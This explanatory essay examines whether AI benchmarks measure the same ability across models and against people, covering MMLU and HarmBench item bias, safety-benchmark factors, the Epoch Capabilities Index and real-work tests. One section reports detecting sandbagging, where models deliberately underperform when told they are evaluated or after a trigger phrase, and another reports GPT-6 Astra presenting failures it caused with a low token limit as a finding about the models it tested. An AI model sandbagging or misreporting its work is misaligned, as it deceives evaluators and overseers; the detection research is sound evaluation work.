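When people compare AI models on a leaderboard, they treat a gap between the models' scores on the same questions as a gap in ability. This assumes that the test is invariant across the models. Developers train models on different data and for different purposes, so evaluators need to check this assumption.

Sühr and colleagues give an example from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. Law accounts for 1,763 of the questions and chemistry for 303. If a developer tunes a model on legal texts and its accuracy on the law questions rises by ten points, its MMLU average rises by about 1.3 points. The average would still rise slightly even if the model's accuracy on chemistry fell by 50 points. Sühr and colleagues consider it absurd to claim that such tuning increases general intelligence. The tuned model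 answers law questions correctly more often than other models of the same general ability, which is a failure of invariance. Giving all 57 subjects equal weight would reduce the effect but not remove it.

Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, tested for differential item functioning (DIF) among 1,000 open-weight models. They sorted the models into ten ability bands and compared three model families with Meta's Llama family, item by item. They found moderate or large DIF in 43% of items for Mixtral, 45% for Solar and 30% for Yi. On the usual scale, moderate DIF starts at an odds ratio of about 1.5.

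These figures cannot be used to tell whether MMLU favors any family overall, because the ability bands are based on the same items, so a net advantage would look like higher ability. Many models in a family are also derived from the same base model, and a gap in that model's knowledge can reappear in all the models derived from it, which makes the DIF look better established than it is.

### An audit of a refusal benchmark

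The audit *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* applied the same kind of test to HarmBench, which checks whether models refuse harmful requests, a behavior rather than a capability. The auditors estimated each model's overall tendency to refuse, then compared OpenAI and Anthropic models within three bands of that estimate. To avoid false alarms across 398 items, they simulated 5,000 sets of results without DIF and flagged only items with larger differences than chance would normally produce anywhere on the test.

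The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 13 items, and logistic regression flagged 17. Narrower estimates then replaced the overall one. HarmBench has three types of request (direct, embedded in a longer scenario, and for copyrighted text) and sorts its items into seven types of harm.

| Models matched on | Flagged by Mantel-Haenszel | Flagged by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 13 | 17 |
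| Separate scores for three types of request | 1 | 2 |
| Separate scores for seven types of harm | 2 | 5 |

A made-up example shows how an overall score can produce such flags. On a test with 300 direct requests and 100 copyright requests, model R refuses 80% of the direct ones and 40% of the copyright ones. Model S refuses 70% of each. Both refuse 280 of the 400 requests, so an evaluator who matches on the total treats them as equally able. But on a typical copyright item, S's odds of refusing are 3.5 times R's, so the item looks biased. If the evaluator matches on copyright refusal alone, S is compared with models that are equally strict about copyright instead of with R, and the apparent bias disappears.

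The flags may therefore have come from combining different abilities in one score. Other results support this. A statistical model with three abilities, one for each type of request, predicted held-out answers better than any with only one. Estimated abilities correlated at 0.79 for direct and embedded requests, but at only 0.45 for direct and copyright requests. The auditors point out that reproducing protected text depends largely on what an AI model memorized in training, which has little to do with how readily it refuses.

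But the audit does not prove that the developers' models are comparable on the narrower scores. If one developer trained its models specifically to refuse copyright requests, that difference would appear in the narrower estimate as a difference in ability. The test also had little statistical power, so it could easily have missed large differences. By a rough calculation, with 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, an item's observed odds ratio must be nearly 5 to reach ordinary significance and roughly 20 to pass a cutoff that corrects for testing 398 items.

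A single score can be accurate and still be a poor guide to choosing a model. R and S refused this mix of requests equally often, but a company worried about copyright should choose S, and one worried about direct requests should choose R. With a different mix, either could rank first.

### Eight safety benchmarks and 192 models

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave 192 models 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. For the 134 models with complete data, they then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that could explain the correlations between benchmarks.

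A single factor explained 47% of the variance between models and fit the data poorly, while three factors explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the first of the three "refusal strictness". Models that score well on HarmBench and two similar tests tend to score badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which gives credit for answering harmless requests that look harmful. The second factor, truthfulness, is almost unrelated to strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. The third, "contextual harm", has a correlation of 0.65 with strictness and is based on two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC. These are the only two of the eight benchmarks graded by simple text matching, so this factor may partly reflect the grading method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot clearly tell from their data whether there are two factors or three.

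Fonseca Rivera and colleagues class five of the eight benchmarks as tests of refusing harmful requests, and only OR-Bench-Hard as a test of unnecessary refusals. A developer could therefore raise a model's average by making it refuse more requests of every kind. Any single safety score requires deciding how many unnecessary refusals are acceptable in exchange for fewer harmful answers.

The fitted models also allow much shorter tests. In an adaptive test, a program estimates the AI model's ability after each answer and chooses the next item expected to be most informative, usually one the AI model has about an even chance of passing. Ten such items ranked models on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard much as the full tests did, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, while using 97% to 99% fewer items. The estimated scores had 18% to 34% less error than those from ten random items. With 50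 items, random selection estimated scores as well as or better than adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

Invariance matters more for short tests, because an item that behaves differently for one developer's models makes up a tenth of a ten-item test but only a small fraction of a full benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked their short tests on models left out of the fitting, but chose those models at random from the same collection. Models from a new family would be a harder check.

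### Detecting changed behavior and swapped models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used item response theory to look for suspicious patterns of answers. If a model has a 90% chance of passing each of ten easy items and a 10% chance of passing each of ten hard ones, it has a 12% chance of passing all the easy items and none of the hard ones. The chance of the reverse pattern is one in 10²⁰, although both patterns give the same total score. A person-fit statistic measures how improbable a pattern is, given the model's estimated ability.

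To test this, the researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This is a simple form of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately misleads an evaluation. At a false alarm rate of 10%, person-fit caught 90% of cases when models became cautious only on their weakest type of harm, and 97% when they became cautious only after a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% when they became cautious on every item, because their answers resembled those of a stricter model. Comparing the new ability estimate with an older one caught 84% of these cases, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% in every condition. The researchers did not test models trained to evade detection.

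The same approach can detect a host that has swapped one model for another. A 40-item test on the right benchmark could distinguish 99.5% of pairs of models by ability. For models with similar abilities, the researchers compared answers to individual items. When they collected new answers from 16 model services, this comparison correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models behind them.

A model can also produce an improbable pattern of answers without deception. If a new developer's training data leaves its model weak on the "easy" items, the model will fail the person-fit check. The researchers set the false alarm rate using models already in their collection, so the rate may be higher for unfamiliar models. Before concluding that a model is sandbagging, an evaluator should check whether related models show the same pattern.

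### Why a strong common factor does not prove invariance

Scores on capability benchmarks correlate more strongly with one another than scores on safety benchmarks do. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed ten capability benchmarks and 156 models, and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Larger models and better training tend to raise every capability score, whereas some safety benchmarks reward opposite behaviors.

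The strength of a common factor also depends on the choice of models. Suppose each of two benchmark scores combines general ability with a separate skill, and each separate skill has a standard deviation of 5 points. Among models whose general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points, the scores correlate at 400/(400 + 25), or 0.94. Among leading models, where the standard deviation of general ability is only 5 points, they correlate at 0.50. A collection that includes both very weak and very strong models will therefore show a strong common factor even if the benchmarks measure quite different skills.

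Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first principal component of scores on four benchmarks, a summary similar to a common factor, explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onward. Krakauer links the decline to the arrival of models specialized in reasoning. Four models are far too few to establish a decline, since the first component of their scores must explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random.

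A comparison between models can be biased even when their scores share a very strong common factor. Suppose that on each of ten benchmarks, differences in ability between models produce a standard deviation of 15 points, and everything else produces one of 5. Each benchmark then has a correlation of 0.95 with ability. Suppose also that half of the models, all from one developer, score 8 points higher on the tenth benchmark than other models of the same ability, perhaps because they saw similar questions in training. That benchmark's correlation with ability falls only to 0.92, so a factor analysis of all the models together would look almost unchanged. But a comparison of developers on the tenth benchmark will be wrong by 8 points. In factor analysis terms, the two groups of models have the same loadings but different intercepts on that benchmark.

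A 75% share also leaves room for large differences. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points and the common factor explains 75% of their variance, the rest has a standard deviation of 10 points. Only some of this is noise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) predicted benchmark scores from a single capability number for each model. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The researchers call this weak evidence that the developers optimize for different skills. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second pattern in its benchmark data, besides general capability, and names it after the Claude models.

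With many results, researchers can separate even closely related abilities. Paquin and Jain estimated that AI models' ability on MMLU's science and mathematics questions had a correlation of 0.965 with their ability on its other questions. Even so, a statistical model that treated these as two abilities predicted held-out answers better than one that treated them as a single ability.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible factor structures, using more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers better than a general factor alone. Under every structure, some items remained correlated after the researchers accounted for the factors. Item response models usually assume no such correlations remain. When some do, related items partly repeat the same evidence, and the item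 response model's error estimates are too small.

Some measures of a common factor provide almost no evidence that one exists. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson) tested 29 models on 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and reported that a general factor accounts for 99.8% of the common variance. The formula for this percentage uses loadings from a model that already assumes a single factor, and its result approaches 100% as a test gets longer. With 428 items, even weak loadings of 0.3 would give 98%. The paper's other checks also found little difference between subject areas, but it did not compare groups of models, so its results do not address invariance.

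### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Benchmarks go out of date quickly, so models released a few years apart often have few tests in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts them on one scale anyway. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

This is the two-parameter model of item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of items. C is the AI model's capability (its index value), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope.

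Models that took several benchmarks provide the links. In the following invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1.

| Model | Older benchmark | Newer benchmark | Index compared with P |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 27% | not tested | −10 |
| P | 50% | 12% | 0 |
| Q | not tested | 73% | +30 |

P scores 50% on the older benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. P scores only 12% on the newer benchmark, so the newer benchmark is 20 points harder. Q scores 73% on the newer benchmark, so its capability is 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty. R scores 27% on the older benchmark, so its capability is 10 points below that benchmark's difficulty. Q therefore leads R by 40 points, although they never took the same test.

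Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, since scores near the extremes give little information about how capable a model is. The scale has no natural unit or zero, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a model's value may shift slightly when new data arrive, even if its own scores have not changed, so citations should include the value's date.

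Because the index uses average benchmark scores rather than single items, its results depend on how test developers group items into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight. The index also treats each score's departure from the curve as independent noise. If an AI developer's models are unusually good at programming, they will do better than expected on several programming benchmarks, and the index will count each result as separate evidence. Its uncertainty intervals are therefore too narrow for comparing developers. Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics, which reduces the problem within those fields.

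### Does a benchmark's difficulty stay constant?

The index gives each benchmark one difficulty and one slope for all models and dates, so it assumes that whole benchmarks are invariant. But a benchmark can become easier for newer models that saw its answers in training, or when evaluators start using better scaffolds. Ho and colleagues say that the results they collected from outside sources were generally not obtained with the same scaffold for every model.

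Errors of this kind in a linking model's score also distort comparisons between other models. If model P had seen some of the older benchmark's answers and would otherwise have scored 38%, the true gap between Q and R would be 35 points instead of 40. In practice, many models link each pair of benchmarks, so independent errors tend to average out, but errors from exposure to old tests do not, because exposure affects most newer models in the same direction.

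Evaluators could test the assumption by letting one benchmark's difficulty differ between older and newer models while keeping the other difficulties fixed. If this predicts held-out scores clearly better, the difficulty has probably changed. The effect can be large. At a slope of 0.1, making a benchmark 5 points easier raises a score from 50% to 62%. The same test can compare models from different developers.

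Ho and colleagues think the difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models do well on them yet. These estimates may fall as better models appear, even if the benchmarks do not change, so tracking the published estimates over time would not be enough to show whether a benchmark measures the same ability in different models.

If every benchmark became easier for new models by the same amount, the scores would look the same as if the new models were more capable. To rule this out, evaluators need to run older and newer models on a new, unpublished test that none of them has seen, using the same scaffold and settings, and compare the gap in scores with the gap the index predicts. If two models are 20 points apart on the index but consistently only 12 apart on the new test, some of the apparent progress is specific to the old tests. The smaller gap could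 also mean that the new test measures a somewhat different ability, so several new tests would be more convincing than one.

### What population do the models represent?

Psychometricians calibrate a test on a sample from a defined population, such as English-speaking adults. Sühr and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on what the corresponding population of language models would be. Some studies use a few well-known models, while others use every model on a leaderboard.

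Leaderboards contain many near-copies, because users tune, merge or compress the same base models and submit the results. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 entries include only 869 distinct models, from 50 combinations of base family and size. If n models fall into equal groups of m, and results within a group have correlation ρ, they are worth about

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. For 1,000 models in 50 groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.5, this gives 95. A significance test that counts 1,000 will report far too many reliable differences.

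Hardy and colleagues found that information about who contributed a model explained about 9% of the variance in leaderboard scores, more than the model's architecture or deployment type did. They caution that this information also reflects differences in documentation and unrecorded training choices. The finding still means that a leaderboard's results depend partly on who chose to submit models.

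Evaluators can keep one model from each base family or cluster standard errors by family. Both methods reflect the amount of evidence more accurately than counting every copy as independent, which makes results look more precise than they are. But they leave few independent models for testing single items, so evaluators may be able to detect only very large DIF.

Experiments that are rarely possible with people can help show what a test measures in AI models. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can change a model's training and observe the effect. For example, they could tune a copy of an open model on legal texts and give both versions all of MMLU. If only the law scores rise, those items respond to legal training without any change in the other measured abilities. This experiment doesn't require a large sample of unrelated models, though researchers would need to repeat it on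 several base models before generalizing. Outsiders can seldom do this with proprietary models.

The population of models also changes quickly. Krakauer notes that models are not independent draws, because developers design each one to improve on its predecessors and often optimize it for known benchmarks. Paquin and Jain estimated the difficulty of MMLU's items separately for 99 early models, such as Llama 2, and 606 more recent ones, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.83, but would have correlated at 0.97 if they had differed only through estimation error. Correcting for that error raises the correlation to 0.86, so the two generations do not share about a quarter of the variation in item difficulty. A short test built from the early models' results could therefore contain items that no longer suit recent models.

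A test may eventually become so easy that evaluators can't check it for invariance. HarmBench's auditors considered three other sets of harmful requests, but current models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average. When nearly every model passes, evaluators would need to test older or weaker models to find out whether the items once favored some developers' models.

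## Do tests made for people measure the same ability in AI?

Developers also compare their models with people. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's results on the SAT, the LSAT and other exams with the distribution of human scores. Such a comparison treats people and models as two groups taking the same test, so it requires invariance between them, although people and models differ far more than two developers' models do.

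Sühr and colleagues argue that nobody has established measurement invariance between people and AI models. The designers of a test write questions for a defined population, give them to a sample of it, and fit a statistical model that links the answers to a latent trait. They then drop or rewrite the questions that fit badly. A score's meaning depends on that fitted model, so the score may not mean the same thing outside the population. For example, nobody would use the SAT to assess young children, because its designers built it for older adolescents. An AI model is further outside the population than a child is, so the test will still give it a score, but that score may not measure the same trait.

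An AI model's score on a test made for people can mislead in two ways. The questions may relate to the trait differently in AI models than in people, or the trait may not be a useful way to describe AI models. Sühr and colleagues therefore want researchers to check the measurement model on data from AI systems before they interpret a score as a measure of a human trait. They show that this interpretation lacks support, but it may still be correct. Researchers have to compare the answers of people and models to find out.

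### Are the same questions hard?

If an exam measures the same ability in people and models, questions that people find hard should generally be hard for models too. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues gave six chatbots a chemistry test with 22 multiple-choice questions that 931 high-school students had taken. The chatbots were an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and each took the test 20 times.

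The students and chatbots had similar average scores, 71% and 76%. But the pass rates that Zeinfeld and colleagues list for each question are almost uncorrelated between the two groups (−0.07). The 95% interval is wide because there are so few questions, from about −0.48 to 0.36, but it still excludes a strong positive correlation. On one question, 48% of the students' answers and 98% of the chatbots' answers were correct. On another, the students scored 66% and the chatbots 24%.

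As a result, the comparison depends on which questions the test includes. The table groups the questions by how hard they were for the students.

| Questions | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 71% | 76% |
| The 11 easiest for students | 88% | 75% |
| The 11 hardest for students | 55% | 78% |

The students would lead by 13 points on a test of only the easier half of the questions, and the chatbots would lead by 23 points on a test of only the harder half. If the questions worked the same way for both groups, the chatbots would lead slightly on each half.

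Zeinfeld and colleagues also tested for differential item functioning (DIF), with people and chatbots as the two groups. Logistic regression flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 questions in the quantitative part of a university entrance exam, which more than 4,800 people had taken. To check for false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of people and repeated the analysis 50 times. Logistic regression then flagged nothing on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, it flagged three questions in more than 10% of the repetitions, and one of these had also been flagged in the comparison with chatbots.

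The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged more questions than the regression did, and for all 20 questions that both methods flagged, it showed the opposite group at a disadvantage. Zeinfeld and colleagues consider this test too noisy and rely on the regression. Noise is unlikely to reverse all 20 results, so a mislabeled sign is a more likely explanation. The pass rates also support the regression. On question 16, the chatbots scored 92% and the students 43%, yet the Mantel-Haenszel results show the chatbots at a disadvantage.

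Two chemistry experts then looked for reasons. The chatbots did better than equally able students on questions that exploit common misconceptions, such as the belief that table salt consists of atoms rather than ions. They did worse on questions with diagrams, subtle wording or long calculations. These explanations are plausible but untested, since the experts knew which group each question favored and did not examine the unflagged questions. The 120 runs come from only six systems, so they are far from independent. Newer models may no longer struggle with diagrams, which would change the pattern of DIF.

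### Order of difficulty and imitation

Studies of other exams have had mixed results. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) compared 18 models with people on reading, US history and economics questions. The models' answers resembled people's most in reading, but the correlations were "not very strong overall".

A model's answers can also rank questions in roughly the right order of difficulty but give inaccurate estimates of how difficult each one is. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which difficulties estimated from GPT-3.5's answers had a rank correlation of 0.87 with those estimated from people's. The typical error was 1.9 units, on a set of questions whose difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2. An evaluator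 could have used GPT-3.5 to sort these questions by difficulty, but not to estimate how hard any of them was for people.

In their own experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 15 fraction-subtraction problems and the answers of 536 middle-school students. They first asked eight model setups to predict a typical student's answers, then told them which of five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, each imaginary student had mastered. Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning switched on improved the most. The rank correlation between its estimated difficulties and the real ones was only 0.24 at first. It rose to 0.86 when they combined the skills at random, and to 0.90 when the combinations were as common as among the real students.

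Neither the low correlation nor the high ones provide much evidence about Gemini's own ability. A model that solves nearly every problem makes too few errors for a reliable ranking of the problems by difficulty, so the low correlation may only mean that the test is too easy for Gemini. The high correlations show that Gemini can work out which skills a problem requires and imitate a student who lacks them. An experienced teacher could do the same, and the imitated answers would not measure the teacher's own ability.

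Even this kind of judgment does not always improve as models become more capable. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) had language models judge how hard the questions in a large reading and writing test were for people. All the models struggled to identify the hard questions, and GPT 5.4, an advanced model, tended to underestimate the difficulty.

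*Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* places 11 models on the same ability scale as students, using 489 questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US school test. The strong models outperformed the average student in grades 4, 8 and 12. This result is sound for these questions, but a model's position on the scale measures its ability only if the questions have the same difficulties for models as for students. If the difficulties differ as much as in the chemistry test, a different selection of questions could move a model far up or down the scale.

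### A general factor in people and in models

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this pattern as general intelligence. AI models show a similar pattern. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* found positive correlations and a general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Haznitrama and colleagues also found a strong factor across ten benchmarks.

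The two factors may have different causes. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the factor in models may simply reflect the amount of computation used in training, which depends on the model's size and the amount of training data. Nothing comparable explains why some people score higher than others. A shared pattern of correlations also establishes at most configural invariance, the weakest level of measurement invariance, which is not enough to compare scores between people and models.

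### Personality questionnaires

Researchers have tested invariance between people and models most directly with personality questionnaires. Sühr and colleagues examine one item from a standard 60-item questionnaire, which asks whether the respondent "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". The questionnaire's designers intended the item to reflect only one of the five traits, open-mindedness. The table compares the item's loadings in a sample of 470 people with those in 100 runs of GPT-4 at temperature 1.

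| Trait | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The scores are standardized, so squaring a loading gives the share of the variance that the trait explains. Open-mindedness explains 36% of the variance in people's answers but about 6% in GPT-4's. None of GPT-4's loadings reaches 0.3, the usual minimum for saying that an item reflects a trait. Sühr and colleagues also had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never changed between runs.

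One weakness of this comparison is that the human loadings describe differences between 470 people, while GPT-4's describe differences between runs of one system. If a researcher asked one person the same question 100 times, the answers would vary with mood and attention rather than personality, and the loadings would probably be low too. The result therefore shows that the questionnaire does not work for runs of GPT-4, but it does not show whether the questionnaire could tell different models apart. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is disputable, and report that having the model play different characters did not produce invariance either.

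*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a 300-item questionnaire. Such questionnaires measure each trait with opposing statements, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". If the trait drives the answers, respondents who agree more with one should agree less with the other. If some respondents agree more readily with everything, those who agree more with one will also agree more with the other. Differences between people mostly reflected the trait, while differences between models mostly reflected a bias toward one end of the answer scale.

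Averages can hide a model's tendency to agree with every statement. Suppose a model answers 4 on a five-point scale to every statement in a personality test, and half the statements about extraversion describe an introvert. The researcher reverses the scoring of that half, so those answers count as 2 and the model's average for extraversion is 3. In one reference sample, people's averages on the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's score would look like an ordinary person's.

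Factor analyses also suggest that tests made for people may not measure the same traits in language models. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, an earlier paper by Sühr and others, did not find the human five-factor structure in models' answers. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) compared people with three models on two questionnaires and concluded that the human traits may not exist in the models at all.

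The broadest study, *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026), gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, one item at a time, to find what structure the answers have. A single component explained 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores, even though the questionnaires cover subjects as different as empathy, values and well-being. Models that scored high on this component agreed more readily with statements about inner experience and less readily with socially desirable ones. Human ratings of the items' content explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were related to the component, so much of its meaning remains unclear.

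The 47.1% figure may also overstate how much ordinary trait scores have in common. Plisiecki and colleagues weighted the items in each questionnaire to capture the main differences between models, rather than using the questionnaire's scoring key. This weighting favors any answering style that runs through all the questionnaires.

Models can reproduce the pattern of correlations in human answers when researchers ask them to imitate people. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, 14 models were given 272 people's answers on one psychological scale and predicted their answers on six others. The correlations in the predictions followed the human ones but were stronger. Finding the human pattern in such answers is therefore no evidence that a model has the traits the scales measure.

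Some of the similarity may also be chance. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 37 models imitate survey respondents. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, the similarity between the models' factor structure and the human one averaged 0.859, where 1 means a perfect match. Chance alone would produce about 0.764, and it could explain the similarity for ten of the models. The evidence of similarity was stronger for a questionnaire about work performance.

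### Why this does not settle the question for capabilities

A personality questionnaire asks respondents to describe themselves, and any answer is acceptable. Developers train models in how to talk about themselves, which can change the models' answers without changing anything else they do. A model can therefore tick "agree" on an item about open-mindedness without being open-minded. Exam questions, by contrast, have correct answers, and a model that keeps subtracting unfamiliar fractions correctly must have some method of subtracting fractions.

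The failure on questionnaires is a good reason to distrust reading models' scores on human tests as measures of human traits. Whether exams measure the same ability in people and models has to be determined with evidence from exams, which so far covers few subjects and mostly models that newer ones have surpassed. The chemistry results are clear evidence against invariance on that test. The low correlations in other studies are harder to interpret, because they may come partly from models making too few errors.

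### What passing an exam shows

A defender of exams can reply that, for practical purposes, it doesn't matter whether GPT-5 reasons like a law student. In Ku's study, it answered nearly 99% of the LSAT questions correctly, so someone who needs LSAT questions answered can use it.

The reply is correct for the tasks in the exam, and also for new questions from the same source if the model did not get its score by remembering published answers.

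People usually give exams to predict performance elsewhere, such as in law school or at work. Suppose that exam scores and job performance have a correlation of 0.5 among people. A candidate who scores two standard deviations above average on the exam would then be expected to perform one standard deviation above average on the job. But both the correlation and the averages come from people. For a model with the same exam score, the prediction could be far too high or too low, and no amount of data on people would reveal the error.

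One reason to expect such errors is that test designers keep questions that separate strong candidates from weak ones and drop those that everyone passes. An exam therefore leaves out many skills that its intended takers all share. A bar exam does not check whether candidates invent court cases, because hardly any would. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a US judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by AI. This incident shows a kind of failure that a bar exam would miss, but not how often models make such mistakes or whether the model involved could pass a bar exam.

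*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) tested whether models could apply their knowledge of teaching to an unfamiliar task. Sixteen leading models rated transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, which are almost absent from training data. The study compared their ratings with those of human experts and with value-added measures, which estimate how much a teacher contributes to students' learning. It concluded that knowing the concepts of teaching did not reliably enable models to judge what helps students learn. Value-added measures are noisy, which would weaken their correlation with any rater's scores. Even so, a high score on an exam about teaching would have been a poor reason to use these models to assess teachers.

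Evaluators can make better predictions from data on models. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, so a model's score in one category helps to predict its score in another. However, knowing the first score reduces the typical error by only about 27%. The prediction also applies only to tasks that resemble benchmarks and to models that resemble those in the data.

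Comparisons between models and people are less likely to carry over from one task to another. Sühr and colleagues cite work by Shi and others indicating that rankings stay stable across tasks only if the models were trained on the same data. People and models learn from very different experience, so a model that beats people on one task may lose to them on the next. On the chemistry test, the ranking reversed between the harder and easier halves of the same exam.

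## Does a test score carry over to real use?

Benchmarks written for AI raise the same problem as exams written for people. Buyers want to know how well a model will do their work, and few people buy a model to answer benchmark questions. A score can help because the work requires the ability that the test measures, or because models with higher scores tend to do the work better, and either can be true without the other.

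A benchmark can predict results at work indirectly, just as shoe size predicts reading ability in a school with pupils of all ages because both increase with age. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations for the strong correlations between benchmark scores. Developers may work on each field separately and make sure that every release improves in all of them, or a single general capability may underlie all the scores. If the first explanation is right, a mathematics score predicts success at legal work only while developers keep investing in both. Epoch AI still considers it an open question whether the Epoch Capabilities Index measures something that translates directly into real-world effects.

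A test can also measure the right ability and still be a poor predictor of results in real use. Suppose two models differ in how well they fix clearly described bugs, but most customers describe their bugs vaguely. The better model for these customers may be the one that asks good questions, even if it scores lower at fixing bugs.

Reproducibility does not guarantee either condition. Ten laboratories may all measure a score of 80% on the same clearly described bugs because none of them varies the quality of the description. Keller and colleagues write that how well tests before release predict a system's later usefulness and risks is an unsolved problem, and that evaluators often neglect tests after release.

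Many benchmarks consist of short, well-defined tasks, while a job combines many of them. If a job has ten steps and a model has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, it completes the whole job 60% of the time. At 97% per step, it completes the job 74% of the time. A two-point difference on a benchmark of single steps becomes a 14-point difference on the job.

Some parts of a job may also be missing from the benchmarks. Models can already write software for AI research, build datasets and optimize a metric that someone has defined. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Epoch AI gave recent models a complete research project, which was to discover a new training technique. The models' best results reached 15% of the improvement achieved by a method that human researchers had published and the models had never seen. Epoch AI has made this comparison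 with only one human method so far, so 15% may not be typical of research projects.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI also tested six models on 11 of its own employees' tasks, which covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, without human help. The score was the share of Epoch AI's criteria for employees' work that the model's output met. Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

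In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may be meeting the easier criteria. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every output if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low token limit for the models it was testing that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the tested models' abilities.

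*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported hand-graded results for six models, including the two that had roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so grading by the same models would probably have inflated the scores.

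Another test of professional work put the two models in the opposite order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although they judged it bad at software engineering.

| Measure | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Roughly tied for first | Roughly tied for first |
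| Criteria met on Epoch AI's tasks | About 82% | 65% |
| Epoch AI tasks completed to employee standard | None | None |
| GDPx | Lower | First |

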